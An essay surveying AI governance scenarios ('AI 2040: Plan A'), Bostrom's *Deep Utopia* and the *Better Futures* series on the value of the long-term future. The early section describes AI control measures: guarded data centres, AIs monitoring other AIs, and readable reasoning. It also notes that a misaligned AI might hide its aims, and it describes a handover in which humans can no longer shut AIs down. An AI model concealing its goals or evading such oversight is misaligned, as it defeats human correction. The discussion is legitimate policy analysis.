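Very fast growth would also bring dangers. Alexander notes that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise about ninefold in ten years, and China might fear that it would soon be defenceless. So the countries limit growth to one doubling a year and keep AI-driven industry in special zones that all of them monitor. Inspectors there also watch for anyone using new medical technology to make biological weapons.

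### The pause in 2035 and the handover in 2040

By 2035, AI equals or surpasses top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops raising the capability ceiling. "AI 2040: Plan A" sets the ceiling at this level because people could still control such systems even if they were misaligned.

The AIs work in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying one out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Security teams repeatedly try to break the defences, and developers keep the AIs' written reasoning readable. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

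With these defences in place, researchers first try to make the AIs honest enough to do alignment research without faking the results. They then put vast numbers of these AIs to work on that research, hoping to develop systems that humans can understand better or even prove to be safe. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could do it in a few years.

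Much depends on whether the AIs are trustworthy. Kokotajlo himself points out that a clever misaligned AI might hide its aims until it was too late to stop it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects that people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development. He also calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen.

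If alignment remains unsolved, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely. That is the safest rule, but the treaty may not last. Every extra year gives hidden projects more time and makes powerful hardware easier to get. Regulators in 2040 might therefore have to choose between a handover they don't quite trust and a pause that is about to collapse.

In the story, the research succeeds. During 2040, regulators hand over more and more institutions and equipment to AIs, until humans can no longer shut the systems down. Alexander says elected and other human leaders would still make everyday policy, while aligned AIs would control what he calls the "sovereignty layer". This would include nuclear weapons, so an AI could refuse a leader who tried to stage a coup or launch missiles without a good reason. The handover is meant to prevent dictatorship, war and the collapse of the deal, but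 it also removes people's ability to correct a mistake in alignment.

Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Alexander says the timing is only to keep the story moving. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, he would give them that long.

### Dividing up space

The epilogue also settles who owns the rest of the universe. Commenters say each person receives a claim to roughly a ten-billionth of reachable space and can sell it. This division is meant to prevent a war for the galaxies or a grab by whoever gets there first. Rules against slavery and torture apply everywhere. One of the scenario's supplements suggests in passing that governments could protect property in space by putting conditions on every probe sent to colonise it, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* draws on this suggestion. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent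 inequality* objects that dividing space this way would make today's differences in wealth permanent.

Values could become permanent too. One commenter imagined a believer who asks a loyal AI assistant to make sure he never loses his religion. Others might copy him to prove their own faith, and whole communities could become unable to change their minds. A defender of the epilogue replied that few people would go that far, and that agreeing to tolerate each other's religions has worked better than fighting over them.

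The defender is right about religious wars, but past believers had no technology that could hold them to their promises for a million years. And a practice that spreads by imitation needs only a few people to start it. The defender's suggested rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up might help.

Responding to a related criticism, one of the scenario's authors said that AIs might become wise enough to solve nearly all such problems, but admitted that this may be very hard to achieve and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

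### The "slowdown" ending of AI 2027 and the rival plans

*AI 2027* already had one ending in which humanity survives. People do a hard reset at a crucial moment and regain control of AI development, though very few people still end up holding power. Mowshowitz compares this ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game, because *AI 2027* made things turn out well to show that they could. Commentary from MIRI also found that the ending depended on unlikely good luck.

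*AI 2040* describes a similar course, Plan C, in which the leading American company uses some of its lead to work on safety. The authors consider it a bad plan because safety researchers would get only a few months. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimates that going from AI that automates programming to AI that could seize control of the world would take about 1.1 years, or about six years under Plan A. Plan A also relies on luck, but it would give people more time to notice their mistakes.

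AI 2040 is more sympathetic to Plan S, a worldwide halt to developing more powerful AI. It grants that Plan S would be simpler and that inexpert regulators would be less likely to botch it. It still prefers Plan A because it expects a complete halt to break down within a decade or so, with less alignment research done in the meantime.

### Is the plan built for AI progress that won't happen?

Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts, set out his remaining doubts in an essay called "Selective Optimism", which Mowshowitz discusses. He thinks Plan A accepts a sudden leap in AI capabilities too readily. Someone who saw today's test results 10 or 20 years ago, he argues, would have expected AI to have already transformed the world, but its practical effects so far have been much smaller. Perhaps AI systems depend more on memorised patterns than humans do, or perhaps clever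 work often fails to produce cumulative progress. Psychology, for example, has had decades of brilliant researchers and still struggles to build on its own results.

Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue had grown even faster than *AI 2027* predicted. He added that automating AI research is itself a practical effect, and probably the most important one. The share of Anthropic's research done by AI has risen rapidly, which supports him on that point. But Ngo's question is whether all that work will produce much better AI, which a count of completed tasks can't show.

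If Ngo is right, the plan would delay useful technology to prevent an emergency that wasn't coming soon. Alexander concedes that if AI produces only a few neat inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything.

Ngo also complains that the scenario is an optimistic forecast, which makes it hard to distinguish what the authors want from what they consider realistic. In the story, AIs take over only two years after alignment becomes a science. He thinks ordinary people could not understand and consent to the change that quickly, and he advised the authors to remove every date after the deal. Mowshowitz answers that critics would have mocked a plan without dates. But he also says the authors would prefer a slower handover, so the year in the title is a poor guide to what they recommend.

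### Domestic politics and nationalisation

The plan's focus on the deal with China can make American politics look easier than it is. Ngo expects leaders to fear AI mainly because it could change who holds power in their own countries. Republicans fear censorship by technology companies, Democrats fear billionaires, and the Chinese leadership fears unrest. He thinks a treaty would be more durable if it grew out of national laws, and that constant talk of a race could help cause a race. Mowshowitz also dislikes the race framing, but says people in Washington think that way and would dismiss a plan that ignored it.

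The authors now agree more with Ngo about the order of events. In August they suggested that America might start with its own regulations and then extend them abroad. One option would reserve about 70% of companies' computing power for customers, leaving less for building stronger AI. Kokotajlo thinks this would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the government wouldn't take over the AI companies if the public is angry and both presidential candidates want to look bold. The commenter noted that the United States once banned alcohol and has legal powers to direct private industry, and doubted that any government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands.

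The scenario does include a version of this in Plan B, where the United States tries to sabotage Chinese AI and merges the major American companies' work into one project under the president. Plan B also shows the drawback, since one person would control all of the strongest AI. But AI 2040 doesn't explain why voters who are frightened of AI companies would prefer Plan A, which lets those companies keep their businesses.

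Some critics fear that controls on chips would lead to a surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that the rules would mainly affect specialised AI chips, which are very different from the ones in phones and laptops. A few large companies make these chips, so their factories should be easier to regulate than prescription drug factories. This is a good answer for the early years, but as ordinary computers get more powerful, governments might want to control those too.

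### Open research and stockpiled chips

Research transparency may be the hardest part of the plan to achieve. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by someone who works on AI audits at the research organisation METR, calls it "a very tall order". The world's most powerful companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The author supports it but expects the world to settle for more limited outside audits.

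Publishing algorithms could also be dangerous. Anyone can already download certain AI models, and a commenter worried that newly published techniques might make these far more dangerous. Plan A favours progress through bigger data centres over better algorithms because nobody can recall an algorithm once it is out, and publishing algorithms seems to work against that. The defence is that companies would have less reason to look for risky breakthroughs if they could not keep them secret and profit from them. That might reduce the number of such breakthroughs, but even one could do serious harm.

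Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises the other half of this choice. It compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then building huge structures out of dry wood to study it. The wood represents computing power, which grows quickly in the scenario. In the first year, 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world's computing power, which implies a total of 280 million. By 2034 the total is 60 billion, more than 200 times as much.

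"AI 2040: Plan A" answers that both sides would destroy the new chips if the deal broke down. This would work best if one country openly quit the deal. It would be less reliable if cooperation broke down gradually over several years and each country was reluctant to destroy hardware that by then ran most of its economy.

The countries also need a way to settle arguments before they get that far. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in great detail how to make computing visible but has no procedures for making decisions. Suppose American inspectors judged a Chinese experiment dangerous and China disagreed. In the scenario, the countries discuss it and perhaps agree on a ban, but it is unclear what happens if they don't agree.

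### What governments, companies and individuals would have to do

Most of the work falls to governments, because only they can negotiate the treaty, send inspectors, license data centres, limit growth and pay the dividend. Companies have to declare their chips, publish their research and accept monitoring. A few could start some of this voluntarily, but a company that published its methods alone would mostly help its competitors.

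The individuals Kokotajlo asks for help are mainly specialists. He wants engineers who understand hardware to build devices that would verify a pause in training, and tools that let inspectors audit a data centre without seeing private data. He wants people who work in policy to push for chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers, limits on how much computing power companies use for research, and more AI expertise in government. Much of this would be useful even if China never signed an agreement.

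Alexander suggests a smaller job for everyone else. When a politician proposes a retraining scheme or a ban on data centres, he says, people should ask where the politician thinks it will all end up, and whether that is at least as good as Plan A. If it isn't, they should consider demanding something better.

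## Life after the problems are solved

Alexander's question about where a policy will end up also applies to Plan A. By the late 2030s in that scenario, most Americans receive a large dividend and have no paid job, so they have to find something else to do with their days.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024), the philosopher who proposed maxipok, supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, until no practical task needs human effort. He then asks what would give life a point. The book takes the form of fictional lectures with interruptions from students. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, notes that Bostrom tries out ideas and hedges on several key questions instead of defending one thesis. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom says he isn't trying to sell this future, only to think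 through what it would involve.

### From plenty to a world that needs nobody's help

In his book, Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of utopia, each more extreme than the last. Daniel Smith's summary on a Times of Israel blog describes the first as a utopia of governance and culture and the second as one without scarcity.

| Kind of utopia | What has changed | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
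| Governance and culture | Laws and customs are much better | Most of what they do now |
| Post-scarcity | There is plenty for everyone | Work |
| Post-work | Machines do the paid work | Exercise, study, bring up children |
| Post-instrumental | Machines do these things better too | Almost nothing, for practical purposes |
| Plastic | People can alter their bodies and minds at will | Almost nothing, and human nature no longer sets the limits |

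More wealth doesn't automatically lead to less work. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would become four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. Bostrom reckons people now work perhaps 25% less. They have mostly used the extra wealth to buy more, partly to keep up with their neighbours.

People might still want more in a post-work world. If two billionaires each want the biggest yacht in the world, no amount of growth can satisfy both. But they couldn't get a bigger yacht by working harder, because AI would do nearly every job better and more cheaply. A few jobs may be exceptions. Bostrom told Johnathan Bi that some people might insist on a human priest or politician even if a machine could do the same things (*Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, 2025).

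Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and thinks a good leisure culture could deal with it. Schools would teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation, as well as preparing them for work. Hammerton finds this part of the book especially persuasive, partly because Bostrom gives historical examples.

"Deep redundancy" is harder to deal with, because it affects what people do in their free time. A retired man may go running to keep his heart healthy and take a Spanish class so that he can talk to his son-in-law. In a post-instrumental world, tiny robots could keep him fit while he slept, and AI could edit his brain so that he woke up speaking Spanish. Teaching him Spanish this way would be much harder than keeping him fit, because the AI would have to read up to trillions of connections between his brain cells, work out what they store, and change them without damaging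 his other memories or his personality. Bostrom thinks this would take a mature superintelligence.

Even parents might not be necessary, because an AI could be better at changing nappies, teaching and comforting a child. Bostrom compares practical needs like these to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together and gives them shape. He wonders whether people without such needs would become contented blobs.

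### What would still be worth doing

Bostrom asks what could fill such a life by starting with an empty one and adding one value at a time. The Independent reports that he calls these values "five rings of defence" against futility.

Bostrom begins with **pleasure**, meaning how good an experience feels. Someone who lies in bed feeling blissful for no reason has pleasure and nothing else. He thinks people dismiss this too quickly and might change their minds if they tried it. He even suggests it could be the most important value.

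**Experience texture** is what an experience contains besides the good feeling. For example, a listener might enjoy a fugue because she can follow how its voices fit together. With an improved brain, she might also enjoy music that no human today could understand.

**Autotelic activity** is activity worth doing for its own sake. Dancing in the kitchen is an example, since most people who do it have no further goal.

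**Artificial purpose** comes from a goal that people set themselves so that they have something to strive for. Golfers could carry the ball to each hole by hand, but their goal is to get it there with a club. In a solved world, people would similarly have to make not asking the AI part of the goal.

**Sociocultural entanglement** means that people's ties to others and to traditions give them reasons to act. An AI might write a better wedding speech than the best man, but the couple would be disappointed if he used it. A family that sent robots to perform its religious rituals wouldn't be keeping up the tradition.

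Bostrom thinks that all five could exist in a solved world. Pleasure and experience texture could be far greater than they are now, and people could invent as many games as they liked. The purpose people get from being useful, for instance by earning a living for their families, would mostly disappear. He expects most of the remaining natural purposes to come from other people and from traditions. He thinks relationships may be especially durable, because a child might still want her own father even if a robot that looked exactly like him were a better parent.

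He also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He says today's emergencies hide these values the way sunlight hides the stars during the day.

Whether such a life would be meaningful is a separate question. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has a theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. By that standard, people in a solved world would not have meaningful lives, because machines would produce anything valuable without them. Bostrom asks why being virtuous and loving the good things that already exist isn't enough, and he develops a theory of meaning on which it can be.

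Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure, which we would need to know to judge the trade. The objection is strong. If two women love their village equally but only one dug its well, most people would probably say the well-digger's life had more meaning. Appreciation may be enough for a good life even if it doesn't replace the meaning that came from digging the well.

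### How much purpose would people lose?

In *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander, who helped to write "AI 2040", suggests that people who feel that permanent bliss is cheating could study art, or climb Everest if that still feels too easy. If they insist on making a difference to somebody, person A could promise to be sad unless person B climbs the mountain. B would then climb it for A's sake, and A would have helped B by giving him a purpose.

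Alexander finds this gimmicky, and Bostrom himself calls the bare version a bit hokey. The wedding speech is a better example, since the couple want the best man to give it because he is their friend, not because he needs something to do.

The strictest standard would be to make a unique and interesting contribution that improves many people's lives. Alexander doubts anyone could meet it in a solved world, but adds that most people don't meet it now. Karnofsky makes a similar point in *Visualizing Utopia* about readers who want to do something as meaningful as saving lives. He says most people don't have jobs like that, and as far as he can tell, those who do are no happier or more fulfilled.

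This is a good reply to someone who fears losing the chance to be a hero, but people can be needed without being unique. A bus company can easily replace a driver, but his six-year-old still needs him to make her dinner. In a post-instrumental world, she would still want him to make it but would no longer need him to. That is a real loss for ordinary people, though a smaller one than losing the relationship.

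Alexander is more pessimistic than Bostrom in other ways. He doubts that sport would survive, because a computer that fully understood genetics and training could predict how much each weightlifter would lift. People still play chess although computers have beaten the best humans since the 1990s, so losing to machines doesn't ruin a game, but knowing the result beforehand might. Bostrom briefly suggests zones without utopian technology, where a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. Alexander likes this idea but asks what should happen if the climber changes his mind and calls for help. He thinks arguments over such questions could make politics a lasting source of meaning.

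Calum Chace, who writes about AI, rejects the idea that all problems will be solved. In the past, he says, solving one problem has always revealed several new ones, so he expects a world that keeps getting a little better and is never finished. He may be right, but new problems wouldn't necessarily make people useful again, because if AI is better than humans at solving problems, it will be better at solving the new ones too.

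Loss of purpose is a weak reason to prefer a world that still has its problems. A firefighter may find his job very meaningful, but nobody should start fires to keep him busy. Bostrom thinks getting rid of the bad things in human and animal lives might be reason enough to want a solved world, whatever else it contained.

### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

Even people who would like to end disease and poverty often dislike the worlds that utopian writers describe. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports testing some descriptions of utopias on several hundred people. None reached an average of 4 out of 5. The most popular one emphasised freedom, although most of the people surveyed were on the political left. Single features, such as a world where no one goes hungry, scored 4.5 or more, so people seem to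 agree about individual features even though they dislike the complete descriptions.

Karnofsky thinks utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because it is hard to describe many ways of life at once, and alien because they leave out things people value in their present lives. One of his examples is the novel *Walden Two*, in which people work four hours a day and spend the rest on music, chess or tennis. Each detail sounds like an improvement, but he can't help picturing fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. A writer can avoid these problems by promising only freedom and choice, but then readers have nothing to picture.

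His solution is to describe a range of utopias. The most conservative is today's world without cancer, and in the most radical, everyone feels perfect pleasure all the time. In one of the worlds between them, people compete to make ambitious art. A "song" might be a simulation in which the listener lives through 50 years of someone's life, including a long marriage, and hears the actual song in a bar soon after the divorce.

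Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, treated this as a design problem in a series of essays on what he called Fun Theory. *31 Laws of Fun* (Yudkowsky, 2009) summarises their advice. He tells writers to imagine a typical day long after the good news has worn off, because a peasant who would be delighted to hear that he never had to work again might be bored two months later. He concludes that a good world should replace drudgery with better challenges, which people should meet with their own strength or with tools they understand. People should also plan their own lives under stable rules that apply to everyone, without being overshadowed by vastly superior beings.

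### An ordinary Tuesday

Suppose Marta, a former nurse, has lived in a solved world for 20 years. On Tuesday morning she swims in a lake, though her body would stay fit without it. She spends two hours learning Portuguese from a book and then makes soup for her brother. In the afternoon she rehearses with a choir of 40 amateurs, where two altos have fallen out over a solo. In the evening she writes a speech for her niece's wedding.

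Marta's day fits most of Yudkowsky's rules. It is a typical day, she does things for herself, and the choir is small enough for people to notice how well she sings. The concert and the wedding also connect this Tuesday to the rest of her life. Yudkowsky warns that playing one great video game after another doesn't make a life story.

Learning Portuguese works less well as an artificial purpose. Yudkowsky argues that a challenge feels less real when there is a way around it, even to someone who refuses to take it, and Marta knows she could be fluent by Wednesday. Golfers don't have this problem because getting the ball into the hole is of no use to them outside the game, whereas Marta wants to speak Portuguese. Artificial purpose therefore seems to work best when people don't care much about the result, and it may be a poor substitute for learning something they want to know.

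One solution would be to make the shortcut harder to get. Yudkowsky suggests putting difficult locks on dangerous options, and he doesn't think more choice always makes people better off. But if someone else makes Marta learn her verbs the slow way, she loses some of the control over her own life that he also wants her to have.

Karnofsky complains that descriptions of utopia sound dull, homogeneous and alien. The quarrel between the altos helps to keep this day from being dull. The day would sound homogeneous if everyone had to join a choir, so it matters that Marta's brother can spend his afternoon playing virtual basketball. The day doesn't sound alien, but only because it is close to the conservative end of Karnofsky's range. If all the singers had edited jealousy out of their minds, the rehearsal would be calmer, but many readers would like it less.

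That reaction is weak evidence against the calmer choir. Yudkowsky points out that Benjamin Franklin would find parts of today's world horrifying, and he thinks this is because the world has improved. A commenter asked how anyone could know that Franklin would be wrong. Karnofsky's answer is to change things gradually and let different groups make different choices, so that people can see how each change turns out. He thinks this is how the world has improved so far. This would be harder if an intelligence explosion made all the changes available at once.

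### What people can still affect now

If Marta stayed in bed on Tuesday, the choir would be one singer short and her brother would eat something else. When she was a nurse, a mistake with a dose could have killed someone. In a solved world, machines would do all the practical work whether or not she helped, so what she does would make a difference only when it matters that she is the one doing it, as with the speech.

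People's efforts now can still affect whether that world arrives, who shares in it and how many people suffer in the meantime. Bostrom thinks somebody should ask what happens after success, but that we should spend most of our time making sure we succeed. The obstacles he lists are alignment, misuse and the treatment of digital minds. He hopes that whoever has to choose what kind of future to build will read his book first.

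He has applied the same reasoning to his own career. Since his late teens he has thought of philosophy as having a deadline, because superintelligent AI or cognitively enhanced humans would eventually do it much better. So he chose questions whose answers might matter now rather than in a few hundred years. He thinks the eternal questions can wait, and suggests that people with very long lives might want to save some of them to enjoy later.

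Yudkowsky expects that few people will need rescuing in a good future, and he advises anyone who wants to confront dangers to the whole planet to do so now. Karnofsky worries that if every description of a wonderful future sounds unappealing, people will stop caring whether they lose it.

Any particular person may still be unable to do much about AI. When the host of *Clearer Thinking* asked what people could do today to improve global coordination, Bostrom said it was hard to find anything with really high leverage. But Marta's patients needed her to get the dose right, whether or not she affected AI.

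## How narrow the target of a near-best future is

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in their essay series "Better Futures" that a world like Marta's, which most people would probably call a utopia, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value humanity could have reached. Forethought, the research group where they both work, published the series in August 2025.

### Surviving times flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) expresses the expected value of the future as S × F, where S stands for surviving and F for flourishing. S is the probability that we get through this century without an existential catastrophe. F is how good we should expect the future to be if we do, as a percentage of the best future we could feasibly achieve.

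MacAskill puts S, the chance that we avoid catastrophe, above 80%, and F, the expected value of the future if we do, below 10% of the best feasible future. At 80% and 10%, the future's overall expected value is 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk.

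The first three rows below use MacAskill's figures, and the last swaps the numbers in the first.

| S | F | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 10% | 80% | 72 points | 2 points | 1/36 |

Flourishing offers the larger gain whenever S is greater than F. Someone who expects a catastrophe but thinks any survivors would do very well should conclude from the same model that survival offers the larger gain.

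MacAskill adds that a world that only just avoids catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, so its F is likely to be lower than average. That makes rescuing it less valuable than it is in the model.

But a large possible gain doesn't give anyone influence unless they can help bring it about. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that it's much less clear how to improve F than how to improve S, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are about equally important.

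### Wrongs that people didn't notice

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) offers a reason F might be as low as 10%. It argues that very few of the futures we might get are mostly great, unless people deliberately try to find out what is best and bring it about. A "mostly-great" future is at least 50% as good as a best feasible future, and a eutopia is at least 90% as good. The paper defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

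Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments. Often even the victims did not see that these were wrong.

They think the same is true today. Farmers keep tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions, and this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. People who don't care about animals usually have their own examples. An opponent of abortion sees over 70 million wrongful deaths a year, while someone who cares equally about people in all countries sees millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. These people disagree about what has gone wrong, but each thinks the world has lost a large part of its potential value.

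This is good evidence that a society can commit terrible wrongs without noticing. It is weaker evidence about rich future societies, because wealth and technology might fix some wrongs without any moral progress. If meat grown in vats became cheaper than meat from animals, factory farming could end even if nobody changed their mind about it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion very happy people live as they like, on Earth or beyond it. There are no wars, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer.

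They argue that even this world could contain a serious mistake. Perhaps it should have had far more people, or fewer people with better lives. Perhaps its people own digital minds that should be free. But if they gave digital minds the vote, those minds might soon outnumber humans and take over, which would be a disaster if human values matter most. Or perhaps its people spend their lives on art and friendship when only pleasure matters, or the other way round. For many of these questions, every answer would be a serious mistake on some reasonable moral view.

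### What happens if value is a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a low score on one makes the overall value low. For example, a future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74 but a product of only 0.07.

Suppose a future's score is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half, so the average score is (1/2)^N. With five factors, the average is 1/32, or about 3%. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, while the best one in a thousand score about 0.48 or more. If we treat 0.48 as the best feasible score, a mostly-great future must score at least half that, or 0.24, and only about 1.5% of futures do.

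The model shows how easily a future could be good in most ways and still fall far short, but it doesn't show that value works like this. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such a future to a person whose life goes well in every way except for severe depression, and who may therefore be closer in wellbeing to an average person than to the best-off. This is plausible for depression, but less so for a flaw like a lack of diversity. A world of very happy and free people who are all rather alike sounds disappointing, but not close to worthless.

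The factors are probably not independent either. A society that argues openly and corrects its mistakes would probably do better on all of them. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same value, their product averages 1/6, or about 17%. Moorhouse accepts this and sees it as an opportunity, since making the factors more correlated raises the expected value of the future even if no single factor's average improves.

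The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different problem in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), a summary of the essay ("finm" is Moorhouse's username). If a great many factors have to go right, fixing one of them achieves very little, because the others will still be wrong. Shulman therefore thinks effort is worth more in worlds that would turn out very well unless something like a permanent dictatorship prevented it.

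MacAskill replied that it depends on how many factors there are. With five, raising the average of one factor from a half to 1 doubles the expected value from about 3% to 6%. With a hundred, the expected value also doubles but stays close to zero. He also pointed out that someone might get the chance to fix the last remaining mistake, which would be far more valuable, though few people are likely to be in that position or to know that they are.

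### Isn't common-sense utopia good enough?

Moorhouse and MacAskill take seriously the obvious objection that a hundred billion wonderfully happy people is enough. They measure value with gambles, so one future is twice as good as another if a 50–50 chance of getting it or extinction is exactly as good as getting the other for certain. Their own intuition is to choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken.

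Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument concerns whether value has an upper limit. On the total view in population ethics it has none, because a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Twice as many equally happy people are therefore twice as good. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Even a civilisation that filled every one of those galaxies would need to use nearly all its resources in the best possible way to come close to that value, because Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses to be far better than the rest. The target is therefore very narrow on views that set no upper limit on value.

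An upper limit on how valuable the future can be seems to make the target wider. Suppose the value of the future is f(x) = x/(1 + x), where x is the number of star systems that contain a common-sense utopia. This value approaches 1 as x grows but never reaches it. A future with one such system has a value of 0.5, which barely counts as mostly great, and a future with a thousand has a value of 0.999.

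However, the target is wide on this view only if we subtract the bad from the good before applying f. Suppose people settle 10^22 star systems, and one of them is as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. If we subtract first, the score stays almost exactly 1. If we instead apply f to the good and the bad separately and then subtract, the score is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so one bad system removes half the value.

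The limit also has to apply to the value humanity adds, not to the value of the whole universe. If the universe already contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can change its total value only slightly. A smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range, so a view that limits the universe's total value is in practice much the same as one with no limit.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find the remaining easygoing view implausible. If a million galaxies of happiness exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of misery, the future would score 0, the same as extinction. Adding one more happy star system would raise the score to 0.5, so a future with a million galaxies of misery would count as mostly great. They also think the view might imply that extinction is preferable, because on this view the worst futures can be much worse than the best ones are good.

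But views without a limit lead to strange conclusions too. On these views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would consider this a good reason to reject these views.

People who are unsure which view is right could average across views. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three equally likely views. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on one and 0.8 on each of the other two, so its average is about 0.53 and it would count as mostly great.

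They object that this method assumes the best feasible future is equally valuable on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would then have had to give the view without a limit less than a billionth of its previous weight, just because there was more space to fill. They prefer methods that give that view more influence, but don't claim to have settled how to compare moral theories. Anyone who prefers another method can still reasonably think that common-sense utopia is good enough.

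The Effective Altruism Forum discussed the series for a week in April 2026 (Tremlett, 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse admitted that describing futures as fractions of the best feasible value can create the wrong mood. A future with only 1/100,000 of that value sounds bleak, but it could still be far better than today's world, and its people's joy and freedom would be real.

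Falling short of a near-best future may not affect anyone's own life much. Daily life would be no worse if distant galaxies stayed empty. People who want to avoid an AI catastrophe and live in a happy, free society can therefore ignore much of this argument when they think about their own lives. It matters more to people who want the whole future to go as well as possible.

### Narrow targets that people hit anyway

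A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Birds fly too, though nobody designed them, because natural selection favoured animals with working wings.

People might find out what is best and aim for it. Some readers of early drafts thought this was so likely that even a global dictator would probably create a mostly-great future eventually.

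MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people who agree on how to improve the world now would also agree on what a near-best future looks like. People with different views of what makes life good can agree to cure diseases, because health is useful for almost any goal. Once they have run out of such improvements, the futures they want will differ more the further they pursue their own goals. Someone who cares only about pleasure may want a world of blissful minds with no other interests, which someone who values achievement would find almost worthless.

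Past moral progress doesn't reassure them much. Modern values naturally look like progress to people who hold them. Societies may have adopted these values for reasons that won't last, such as an economy that depends on educated workers. Women and enslaved people could also protest and organise, which chickens can't do and digital minds couldn't do if their makers designed them never to complain.

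Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and weak reasoning, but people would still have to follow their advice. If an AI told a man that, after a million years of reflection, he would give the money for his wife's birthday present to strangers, he would probably still buy the present.

Present-day billionaires offer little reason to expect that more wealth will make people more generous, though it might, since there is a limit to how much someone can enjoy spending on themselves. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that.

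The nature of morality also poses a dilemma. If there are objective moral facts, they may be so alien to what people want that nobody acts on them. If there are none, people have little reason to end up with the same values, even after long reflection. The first half is more speculative, because nobody knows how strange the moral facts would be. Most people have also come to accept some moral ideas that would once have seemed very strange, such as equal rights for women.

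MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even if people's values never come together, this doesn't give each person a reason to grab as much power as possible, because even a successful power-seeker would achieve very little. Someone who increased their share of the world's power a hundredfold, from a billionth, would still control only a ten-millionth of it. They think we can do more good by assuming that people, and perhaps AIs, would come to agree under good conditions, and by helping to create those conditions.

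### Trade between people who disagree

Agreement among a minority might be enough for a near-best future if people can trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a small group wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group could have all the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they want, since most people don't care what happens in other galaxies.

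MacAskill and Moorhouse think deals between groups with different values are the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future. If one group values happiness and another values wisdom, for instance, they could use the same resources to create minds that are both very happy and very wise. Superintelligence could help people find such deals and write contracts nobody can break.

Trade works less well between groups that each want everything. If Annie and Bob want to fill the universe with worshippers of different gods, neither gains much from a compromise. A dictatorship would represent very few views, and the right one might not be among them. Under majority rule, the majority might ban whatever a minority considered most valuable.

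Threats could do even more damage. If Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, she gains his resources and a reason to threaten someone else.

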